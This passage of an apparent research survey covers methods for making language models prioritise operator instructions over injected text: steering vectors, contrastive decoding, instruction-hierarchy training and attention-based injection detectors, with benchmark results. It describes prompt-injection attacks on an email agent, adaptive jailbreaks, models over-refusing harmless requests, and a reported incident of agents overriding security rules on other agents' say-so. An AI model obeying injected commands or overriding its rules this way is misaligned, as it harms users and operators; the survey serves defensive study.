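| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61% → 74% | 9% → 6% |

Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the smaller changes could be noise. The two columns also measure different things, and a model that refuses less does not necessarily keep to a word limit or a format. Both vectors made the models easier to jailbreak, a side effect that a later section covers.

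Models probably don't have a single direction for following every kind of instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, found a direction that separates prompts whose instructions a model will follow from prompts where it will fail. The direction carried over to new tasks but not to new types of instruction. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025) describes an attempt to build a general direction for T5, an older family of models. The method averages the gradients of the model's error over 100 examples, each with a different instruction and answer, so that the details specific to each example cancel out.

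In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) tried to build a steering vector that makes a model favour the system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often ignores a system prompt that conflicts with the user's message, but it readily follows an instruction described as what most professionals do. Zeng subtracted the model's average activation in system-user conflicts from its average in conflicts involving professional consensus, hoping to transfer the stronger obedience to system prompts. In one test, the system prompt asked for fewer than five words and the user asked for more than thirty. The vector shortened the answer, as intended. When Zeng swapped the two instructions, the vector still shortened the answer, which now favoured the user's instruction over the system prompt.

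Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction-following regardless of role. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the vector only makes answers shorter. A random vector had some effect too, and the evidence comes from a few case studies. Still, the result shows that a vector built to restore the system prompt's priority failed to do so.

### Editing every token or only some

An edit at every position changes how the model represents the operator's rule, the user's request and the injected sentence. Under Stolfo and colleagues' formula, the size of the change varies by token, but only because tokens start at different points along the steering direction. An edit at the last token, as in SAIF, leaves the representations of earlier text unchanged and affects what the model is about to write. Neither edit distinguishes a command in an email from a command in the system prompt.

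*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) makes steering depend on the prompt. During the model's first pass over the input, the software uses a second vector to check whether the prompt is a kind that calls for steering. If so, the software adds the main vector at every later step. In an agent, the software therefore decides whether to steer before the model has read any tool results, such as the contents of an inbox, unless it repeats the check after each tool call.

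DIRECTER, the method with which Kang and Kim check every token, edits only the tokens of a marked instruction. It does this in the key-value cache, where the software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it need not compute them again at each step. With a factor $\alpha$, a saved key becomes

$$k'_j = \alpha\, k_j \quad \text{for each marked token } j \text{ in a steered layer}$$

This multiplies the token's scores by $\alpha$ too, whereas InstABoost adds a constant to them. Kang and Kim set $\alpha$ to 100, so a score of 0.1 becomes 10 and the token's weight before rescaling grows about 20,000-fold. A score of −0.1 becomes −10, which shrinks the weight by the same factor. The edit can therefore nearly remove an instruction from the attention of some heads while making it dominate in others. Raising $\alpha$ from 100 to 100,000 changed little in their tests, presumably because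 the scores were already extreme.

That makes $\alpha$ a poor control for the strength, so DIRECTER varies the number of steered layers. It first ranks the layers by steering each one alone and measuring how much this disturbs attention throughout the model. Then, at each step, it computes the next-token probabilities $p$ without steering and finds the token $\tilde t$ that the steered model prefers. It accepts the steered result if

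$$p(\tilde t) \ge \beta \, \max_t p(t)$$

with $\beta$ at 0.5. Suppose the unsteered model gives its favourite token a probability of 0.60. A steered choice passes if the unsteered model gave it at least 0.30. After a failure, the less influential half of the layers goes first, so 32 steered layers become 16, then 8 and so on. If the unsteered model's second choice is already below 0.30, no different token could pass, and DIRECTER skips the steered run to save time.

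Steering raised the average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's seven scores on three benchmarks from 70.0 to 76.5. Apart from the maths formatting test, the largest gain was on instructions about several long documents, where the score rose from 40.9 to 51.7. Four other models gained between 0.3 and 3.2 points on IFEval. Steering slowed text generation by about 16%.

Kang and Kim also tested whether it matters which tokens are marked. The model's IFEval score, averaged over two scoring methods, was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with the instruction marked and 79.2% with random tokens marked. They infer that DIRECTER is safe to use when the marked span is partly wrong. But their prompts contained no hostile text, and in an inbox a wrongly marked span could cover an attacker's sentence.

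### Comparing the model with and without its system prompt

Contrastive decoding requires no search for directions or layers. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a version called classifier-free guidance, which developers first used to make image generators keep to their prompts. Let $c$ be the full prompt and $\bar c$ a "negative prompt" that leaves out the system prompt or only its detailed rules. For each candidate token $w$, the software computes

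$$\log \hat p(w) = \log p(w \mid \bar c) + \gamma\left[\log p(w \mid c) - \log p(w \mid \bar c)\right]$$

and rescales the results into probabilities. At $\gamma = 1$ the negative prompt cancels out and the model behaves normally. Above 1, every token that the system prompt made more likely gains further. Mu and colleagues also rule out any token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely token under the full prompt, so that the formula cannot promote an absurd choice.

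Suppose the email agent is choosing between starting a summary and calling the mail tool. It gives the mail tool a probability of 0.30 with the operator's rule in the prompt and 0.60 without it. At $\gamma = 2$, the new weights are proportional to $p(w \mid c)^2 / p(w \mid \bar c)$. The mail tool gets 0.09/0.60 = 0.15 and the summary gets 0.49/0.40 = 1.225, so the probability of calling the mail tool drops to about 0.11. Guidance can only enlarge an effect that the system prompt already has, so if the rule had made no difference and both runs had given 0.60, the probability would have stayed at 0.60.

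Mu and colleagues built a benchmark, RealGuardrails, around 14 system prompts based on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and a similar service, HuggingChat. One part has hand-written user messages, some of which conflict with the system prompt. The other part tries to distract the model with many examples of an unrelated task. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and for a version that the researchers had trained further to follow system prompts:

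| Test | Original, $\gamma = 1$ | Original, $\gamma = 1.7$ | Further trained, $\gamma = 1$ | Further trained, $\gamma = 1.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written conflicts and ordinary requests | 51.9 | 57.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Distractors | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| TensorTrust (attacks from a password game) | 55.4 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| IFEval with the constraints in the system prompt | 66.6 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 83.8 |

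Guidance clearly helped the original model resist distractors and follow precise constraints. The gains on the other two tests were within the margin of error. On a fifth benchmark, which tests obedience to fixed rules, guidance changed the original model's score from 62.3 to 61.1 or 63.2, depending on the negative prompt. Further training alone did better than guidance on all five, and adding guidance after that training brought almost no further gain.

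Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying the system prompt. They also tried split-softmax, which raises attention to the system message, and saw little improvement in any configuration. This result is less favourable to attention steering than most of those its inventors report.

### Contrasting two system prompts

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, replace the system prompt in the second run with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". Let $z^{\text{sys}}$ be the scores for all possible next tokens under the operator's prompt and $z^{\text{def}}$ the scores under the default. The user's message and the text generated so far are the same in both runs. The software picks the next token from

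$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(z^{\text{sys}} + \alpha\left(z^{\text{sys}} - z^{\text{def}}\right)\right)$$

The strength $\alpha$, which is unrelated to DIRECTER's factor, is 0 for ordinary decoding. This is Mu and colleagues' formula with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha$, except for the second prompt and the missing plausibility limit. At $\alpha = 1$, the difference that the operator's prompt makes counts twice.

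Dong and colleagues chose the default prompt because they blame many failures on the helpful manner that training gives a model. Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of the problems right when told to play a student who is bad at maths. At $\alpha = 2$ it got 11%, but its accuracy when told to play a good student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

On IFEval, with the constraints moved into the system prompt, a strength of 1 improved strict accuracy in all five models tested. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points, from 71.8% to 80.3%, and the other four gained between 1 and 3. Dong and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points, but the gains calculated from their listed scores average about 3. At a strength of 2, four of the five models did worse than with no contrast. Moderate strength also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across five phrasings of the same constraints, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy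 ranged from about 57% to 64% without contrast and from 65% to 69% with it.

OffTopicEval is closer to an operator's rule. The system prompt restricts the model to one field, such as medicine, and the test measures whether it answers questions in that field and refuses others. Some of the off-topic questions are disguised. Besides the default prompt, Dong and colleagues tried a purpose-written negative prompt that describes an assistant who answers everything whatever its role. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

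| Second prompt and strength | On-topic questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 98.9% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| Default, $\alpha = 1$ | 72.5% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Default, $\alpha = 2$ | 43.9% | 80.7% | 30.4% |
| Purpose-written, $\alpha = 3$ | 96.2% | 62.8% | 4.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 45 points in refusals comes from the last row. That setting blocked hardly any legitimate answers, but it also did little against disguised questions, and in the other four models refusals of disguised questions fell. The default contrast did better on disguised questions but also turned away more than a quarter of the legitimate ones at $\alpha = 1$ and more than half at $\alpha = 2$. An operator who wants protection against people evading a rule would therefore have to give up a good deal of ordinary use.

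The contrast needs the full set of next-token scores but no access to the model's layers. It roughly doubles the computation because the model processes two prompts.

### What each method must know about the prompt

| Method | What it strengthens | What the software must know about the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction vector (Stolfo and colleagues; SAIF) | One behaviour chosen in advance | Nothing, if the operator always wants that behaviour |
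| Compliance vector (Xiong and colleagues) | Willingness to do what the prompt asks | Nothing |
| DIRECTER | The marked instruction | The exact positions of its tokens |
| Guidance (Mu and colleagues) | The effect of the system prompt or its rules | Which text to leave out of the second run |
| System prompt strength (Dong and colleagues) | The effect of the operator's prompt compared with another | Which text is the system prompt, and what to put in its place |

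A vector added throughout the prompt is easy to use because it needs no source label, but it cannot favour the operator. An instruction vector limits the risk somewhat, because its builder has fixed the behaviour and an attacker cannot change it. A compliance vector has no fixed behaviour, so in the email agent it could strengthen the response to the user's request, the operator's rule or the injected sentence.

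A contrast between two system prompts isolates the influence of one source, the system prompt. The injected sentence is in both runs, and a later section examines whether its influence cancels out. Because the start and end of the system prompt are marked, software can make the swap without interpreting any sentence. But the contrast amplifies the system prompt as a whole. If the operator's software pastes a customer's note or a retrieved document into that prompt but not into the default prompt, any command in the pasted text is amplified along with the operator's rules.

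## How models are trained and built to rank instruction sources

Every amplification method acts on a model that already ranks its instruction sources to some degree, and most of that ranking comes from training. In Mu and colleagues' tests, further training improved adherence to the system prompt more than contrastive decoding did, and using contrastive decoding on the further-trained model added almost nothing. How developers train the ranking therefore affects how much steering can add.

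### Examples of obeying and ignoring

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) described the first method for training a model to rank its sources of instructions. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a stranger's web page had the same authority as the developer's system message. Its ranking put system messages first, followed by user messages, the model's own earlier output, and tool results.

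A model that ignored every low-ranking instruction would be useless, because users' ordinary requests rank below the system message. Wallace and colleagues therefore made two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree with higher-ranking ones, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different messages. The model learned to answer as if the whole request were in the system message. For instructions that conflict with higher-ranking ones, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed that way.

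OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Explaining the hierarchy in the system message was much less effective than training. The trained model also more often refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction found while browsing or using tools as one to ignore. A coding agent that fully learned this rule would ignore even delegated instructions, such as the instruction in the README file to run the tests.

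### Rewards from code, attacks from a model

OpenAI's later method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, first give the ranking an exact form. Start with the set of all possible responses, $\mathcal{B}_0$, and work down from system to developer, user and tool. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, then

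$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if that set is not empty} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the email agent, the operator's rule and the user's request together allow only responses that summarise the inbox without sending mail. None of these responses forwards the files, so the injected sentence has no effect. If the operator had set no rule about mail, a response could both summarise the inbox and forward the files, and the formula would keep only responses that do both. Taken literally, the formula treats a tool result as a low-ranking order, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec gives it no authority. The training tasks avoid this case because each one states an explicit rule for the attacker to break.

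A training example has three parts: a high-ranking message, a short Python program that grades the response, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. The high-ranking message might tell the model to answer only in JSON, or never to reveal a certain PIN. During training, a second model with no safety guardrails fills the slot with an attack. It tries the attack on the current version of the trained model, revises it based on the response and grade, and repeats this until it runs out of attempts. The trained model then answers the final version several times and learns from the grades. The attacker never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them against a model that keeps improving.

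The grader checks only the high-ranking rule, so it stays valid whatever the attacker writes. Language models are less reliable judges. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system message asked for the label "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and the attacker asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge declared the attacker the winner. The researchers also kept the tasks simple, because an attacker could win a counting task by making the model count thousands of words, and training would then reward better counting instead of better ranking.

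Code has a weakness of its own, however. A program that looks for a leaked PIN gives full marks to a refusal, so a model can earn rewards by refusing anything that mentions a PIN. To block this shortcut, the researchers added harmless requests that the attacker rewrites to look forbidden. The system message might contain a secret PIN while the user asks for a dummy PIN to test some software. Refusing counts as failure. Leaving these tasks out had the following effect (all scores in percent, higher is better):

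| Training tasks | Resisting conflicting instructions | Avoiding needless refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 77.3 |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7 | 83.1 | 97.4 | 61.3 |

Judged by resistance and safety alone, the model that refuses too much looks better.

With the full set, GPT-5-Mini's average resistance across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the gain came on conflicts unlike those in training. In multi-turn conversations, the score rose from 83% to 95% when the user contradicted the developer, but stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system message. The score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test rose from 44% to 100%. Science and maths scores held steady, while a measure of how much users like the answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

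Attackers who could adapt still broke the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with bounties for success. These people succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained one. The researchers also trained a model to attack the trained model, and the attacking model's success rate started low and kept rising. The perfect score on the internal test therefore applies only to a fixed set of attacks.

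Guo and colleagues also tried simple additions such as repeating the high-ranking instruction after the low-ranking one, which amplifies an instruction without access to the model's computation. These additions made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant but slightly less capable. In the trained model, they reduced ability more and improved resistance little, sometimes even lowering it. This agrees with Mu and colleagues' result for contrastive decoding, and amplification seems to help most where training has left the ranking weak.

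### Two tasks that cannot both be done

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from its constraints, such as using three bullet points. They found that IH-Challenge and a similar NVIDIA dataset, HieraSuite, contain conflicts between constraints and between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

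To fill the gap, they wrote pairs of text-processing instructions that each operate on the other. The system message might ask the model to wrap the user's message in XML tags, while the user's message asks it to swap upper and lower case throughout the system message. If $T_s$ is the operation in the system message $s$, and $T_u$ the one in the user's message $u$, the right and wrong answers are

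$$y^{+} = T_s(u), \qquad y^{-} = T_u(s)$$

A program computes both, so nobody has to judge them. The model has to treat the higher instruction as an operation and the lower one as the text to operate on.

The researchers trained two small models on 9,544 such pairs. They measured conflict resistance, which is a model's score with a conflicting instruction present divided by its score without one. It rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, averaged over four benchmarks of more realistic tasks. Training on the pairs together with part of HieraSuite gave 18.0 and 10.5 points more than training on that part alone. In one test, a README file contained an instruction for a coding agent to run an installation command. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one summarised the project and asked before running anything, much as the Model Spec recommends for an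 uncertain instruction that could do damage.

Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. A few resistance scores went above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues read this as a sign of over-defence and recommend mixing in examples without conflicts. They did not test attacks tailored to the trained models.

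### Teaching a model that one channel holds only data

A narrower kind of training gives up on a full ranking and teaches the model that one channel never contains instructions. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, add an "input" role for outside text. In a typical example, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the input, and the input reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" The preferred response $y_w$ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one $y_l$ is an answer about yoga. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$, divided by the probability that the original model gives it for the same prompt. Training then minimises

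$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)$$ The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, and the yoga answer less likely, than in the original model. This method is called direct preference optimization, and Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues used it too.

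What a model learns from the pairs depends on details such as where the injection appears. An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the injected question at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, and Llama-3.3-70B trained this way sometimes gave no response to it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the model completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks when the training injections always came last and 84.5% when about half of them came at the beginning.

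They also had the original model write both responses, by giving it the recipe request and the yoga question separately. Responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, worked less well as training targets. On InjecAgent, another agent benchmark, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 28.5% after training on GPT-5's responses, compared with 0.5% after training on the model's own.

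Attacks on the finished model succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, down from 14.7% before training. Its performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most 2.7 points on each of eight benchmarks. When asked to reword imperative sentences without obeying them, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%. But an attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of characters still succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1%.

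The training is stored as a small add-on to the model's weights, which whoever runs the model can scale up or down without retraining. Scaling it up lowers the success rate of attacks but slightly reduces ordinary performance. This is one of the few controls that strengthen a model's tendency to prioritize instructions by source rather than its obedience in general. It depends on software to put every piece of outside text in the right channel, and it does not account for delegated authority.

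### Marking the source in every token

So far, the model has learned about sources from the marker tokens around each message. Two other designs write the source into every token's vector before the first layer. ISE (instructional segment embedding), which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a learned vector for each role. ASIDE, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotates the vectors of data tokens instead. If $e$ is a token's usual starting vector, the two designs give

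$$e_{\text{ISE}} = e + r_{\text{role}}, \qquad e_{\text{ASIDE}} = \begin{cases} e & \text{instruction} \\ R\,e & \text{data} \end{cases}$$

The matrix $R$ splits the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The rotated vector has the same length and lies at a right angle to the original. $R$ has no parameters to learn, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it.

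In the email agent, the word "forward" would then enter the network as one vector in the user's request and a different vector in the injected email. An attacker cannot change this by faking a user message marker inside the email, because the serving software chooses the vector using its own label for the text's source.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with up to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions that contained no attacks. They tested the models by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model gets a high separation score if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B) compared with the same models using only marker tokens and a written explanation of which part was which. ISE did not consistently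 raise the score.

Two tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why. In the first, the researchers trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. The classifier was perfectly accurate at the start of the network with both ISE and ASIDE. In later layers, its accuracy fell to about that of the ordinary model with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. In the second test, they gave the unrelated instruction in the data its normal, unrotated vectors and changed nothing else. The model then followed that instruction almost twice as often, so the rotation itself must help keep the model from following instructions in data.

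The effect on real attacks was useful but partial. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a benchmark of commands hidden in text, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Zverev and colleagues tested single exchanges with two roles, not long agent sessions. They suggest adding rotations for a ranking with more levels, but have not tried this.

### How well the ranking holds

A model can break a system message's rule because it ranks its sources badly or because it could not have followed the rule anyway. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, separate the two by testing each task in three settings. In the reference setting, all the instructions are in a single user message. In the aligned setting, they are spread over different sources but agree, and in the conflict setting a lower source contradicts a higher one. For example, the system message asks for the verbs in a text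 while the user's message asks for a Spanish translation. The benchmark has 3,538 examples and covers system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool results. Average scores for some of the models were:

| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
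| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama 3.1 70B had the best reference score in the table and the worst conflict score. It also lost 13.5 points just from having compatible instructions in separate messages.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of conflicting constraints that a program can check, such as writing at least 300 words and writing fewer than 50. They tested each pair both ways, swapping which constraint was in the system message. Otherwise, a model that prefers short answers would seem to respect the system message whenever it asked for brevity. The same problem makes Zeng's steering-vector results harder to interpret. The six models followed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, the models followed only the one in the system message 10% to 46% of the time on average. They rarely mentioned the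 conflict and often favoured one type of constraint wherever it appeared. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0% to 63.8% on short prompts, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% on longer ones.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 newer model configurations on 2,323 conflicts and 365 control tasks. Some of the controls keep the system message's rule but pair it with a request that respects it, and others use tool results with no injection. The models passed 96.6% and 98.3% of these, so their failures elsewhere mostly reflect the conflicts themselves. The table gives the share of conflicts in which the higher-ranking requirement held:

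| Model | System message against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

A model that follows its system message's rules may still obey instructions on a web page, as Grok's scores show. On conflicts with tool results, closed models averaged 79.3% and open-weight models 55.5%. Outsiders can steer only open-weight models, so amplification is more widely available in the group that handles these conflicts worse.

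Resistance also depended on the type of injected command. On average, models resisted 80.3% of injections that tried to leak information and 77.7% of those that called for an unauthorised action, but only 49.8% of those that tried to change the form of the answer, such as its language. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues found an even larger gap in commercial models. Injections in AgentDojo succeeded only 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, but when a tool result contained a harmless, unrelated instruction, GPT-5 followed it 52.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%.

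One explanation is that these models have learned to recognise dangerous requests better than they have learned that a tool result has no authority. McCauley and colleagues cannot rule out that the companies trained their models specifically against some of the actions in the benchmark. If this explanation is right, a general boost to obedience would most increase compliance with injected commands that look harmless.

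The effect of a system-message warning not to trust tool results also varied widely between models. Without a warning, Grok 4.20 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite both resisted about 31% of injections. With a detailed one, Grok resisted 88.9% and Nova 35.2%. Models rarely resisted injections by refusing to work. In a sample of 10,000 cases where a model resisted, it fully completed the user's task in 79% and substantially completed it in another 17%.

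OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so even the best scores here are for an earlier generation. The scores also come from fixed attacks, and Guo and colleagues' experiments show that such scores poorly predict how a model performs against an attacker who adapts.

### More sources than roles

Agents increasingly take in text from sources that a scheme of four or five roles cannot distinguish. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a five-level ranking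 and notes that no published training method had used more than three or four levels.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the fixed levels. In its scheme, ManyIH, the software attaches a privilege number to any span of text, and the prompt begins by telling the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. Two sentences in the same message can therefore have different ranks. Software could then mark a postscript that a user pasted in without reading, if it knew where the postscript began.

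The benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. In the coding half, for example, one instruction asks for tabs and another for four spaces, and the program must also work. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 42.7% of the tasks right, compared with 39.4% for GPT-5.4 and 33.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores are lower than those on IH-Benchmark partly because a single broken instruction fails the whole task. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points between the easiest and hardest versions of the coding tasks, but the easiest version contained no conflicts, so the drop is not due to the number of levels alone. GPT-5.4 solved 15.5% of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% with reasoning set to high.

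The models' results also depended on the specific privilege numbers. When the researchers changed the numbers by up to 3 without altering their order, 8% to 17% of results flipped between right and wrong in five of the six models tested. A model that compared only the ranks would not have changed its answers. Because the tags are ordinary text, an attacker could also put a high-privilege tag in an email. The ManyIH researchers acknowledge this risk but do not test it, and they assume that a trusted party assigns every number.

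## How injected text gains authority inside a model

A command in an email has no authority under any of these rankings, yet many models obey it, so something in the model's computation must give it weight. Researchers have looked for the cause in attention and in how the model represents who is speaking. If injected text works by drawing attention away from the operator's rule, amplifying the rule directly counters that effect. But if the model has mistaken the email for the user's own words, amplifying the rule doesn't correct the mistake.

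### Attention that leaves the instruction

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how much attention each head gave to the original instruction from the last token of the prompt. With ordinary data, certain heads gave the instruction a large share of their attention. When the data contained an injected command, attention in those heads shifted from the instruction to the command, which Hung and colleagues call the distraction effect. Of the several kinds of attack they compared, the more successful ones left less total attention on the instruction.

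They used the effect to build a detector. It relies on heads in which the drop is very consistent, meaning that the instruction's average share of attention on normal inputs, minus four standard deviations, still exceeds its average share under attack plus four standard deviations. They needed only thirty random sentences, with and without a crude attack appended, to find these heads. The detector averages the instruction's share over these heads and flags an input if this average, the focus score, is too low.

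A drop in attention could accompany obedience without causing it. *IterInject* (2026) provides some evidence that attention plays a causal role. Blocking attention to the injected text in middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of successful attacks, compared with 11% to 14% in other layers.

### The same signal in an agent

Hung and colleagues tested short, single exchanges. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried the detector on agents, whose tool results are long and structured. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. They also built their own classifier, AttnDA, which uses every head and weights each one by how clearly its focus shifts under attack, in either direction. The averages over five models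 were:

| Test data | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on simple sentences | Attention Tracker, heads chosen on similar data | AttnDA, trained on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset (single exchanges) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (email assistant) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (tool use over several steps) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

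On AgentDojo, Attention Tracker did little better than guessing, even with heads chosen on AgentDojo data. AttnDA's score shows that attention there still contains information about the attack, but in a different form. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads attended more to the user's instruction when an attack was present. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it is based on the assumption that attacks only draw attention away from the instruction. The head weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with those it learned on the other datasets.

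These numbers are rough because Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples, and when they resampled the training data, about a quarter of the heads did not shift consistently in one direction. Their focus score also compares the user's instruction with the whole tool result. If a head's attention in the email agent moved from a newsletter to the injected sentence, the score would not change, because both are in that result. The test therefore cannot show whether successful injections attract attention within the inbox. It does show that an attack can be present in an agent without the user's request losing attention, so a low share of attention is an unreliable sign that the request needs a boost.

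### A defence that draws attention and does less

A study of automatic grading suggests that more attention to a protective rule may not mean more protection. In *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) added text meant to raise the mark to student answers, then had language models grade them. The attacks raised the mark 56.9% of the time, averaged over five models.

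The researchers then examined attention in one of the models, Qwen3-4B. The attack drew more attention than the marking criteria, which lost some of theirs, as the distraction effect would predict. They compared three defensive instructions by how far each one reduced attention to the injected text:

| Defensive instruction | Position | Attention it received | Reduction in attention to the injected text |
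|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the student's answer as data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 54.5% |
| Check the answer for hostile content | After the answer | 0.071 | 28% |
| Final reminder about how to grade | After the answer | 0.090 | 32% |

The final reminder received the most attention, but the instruction placed before the answer suppressed the attack almost twice as well. Li, Filippov and colleagues attribute this to the earlier instruction's position and to the way it frames what follows. Since tokens never attend to later ones, an instruction placed after the answer cannot change how the model encoded the answer and can only compete with the answer later.

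The evidence comes from a case study of one small model, with attention averaged over every head and layer. The comparison measures attention to the injected text, not the resulting marks. If the pattern holds more widely, the operator's rule in the email agent benefits from coming before the inbox, and boosting its share of attention just before the agent acts could add less than the boost's calculated size suggests.

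### What role probes measure

Ye and colleagues instead argue that the model infers who is speaking from cues such as style and wording, and that these cues outweigh the role markers. They call the resulting error role confusion.

To measure it, they needed a way to read a role from the model's internal activations. Training a classifier on real conversations would not have worked, because user messages differ from tool results in wording as well as in their markers. They instead took passages of ordinary web text and placed each one, word for word, inside the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the role from a token's residual-stream vector $h_t$. All five copies have the same words, so the probe can learn only what the markers change. Its output for the user role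 is what they call Userness:

$$\mathrm{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

Toolness and the other scores work in the same way.

They then applied the probes to text whose style did not match its marker. They took the users' messages from 200 real conversations and put them inside tool markers, as if the messages had come from a web page. Userness averaged between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, which had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and Toolness never exceeded 20%. If the markers determined the role, Userness would have been close to zero. The result was similar for reasoning text. In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the probe classed the model's reasoning as reasoning with a probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text.

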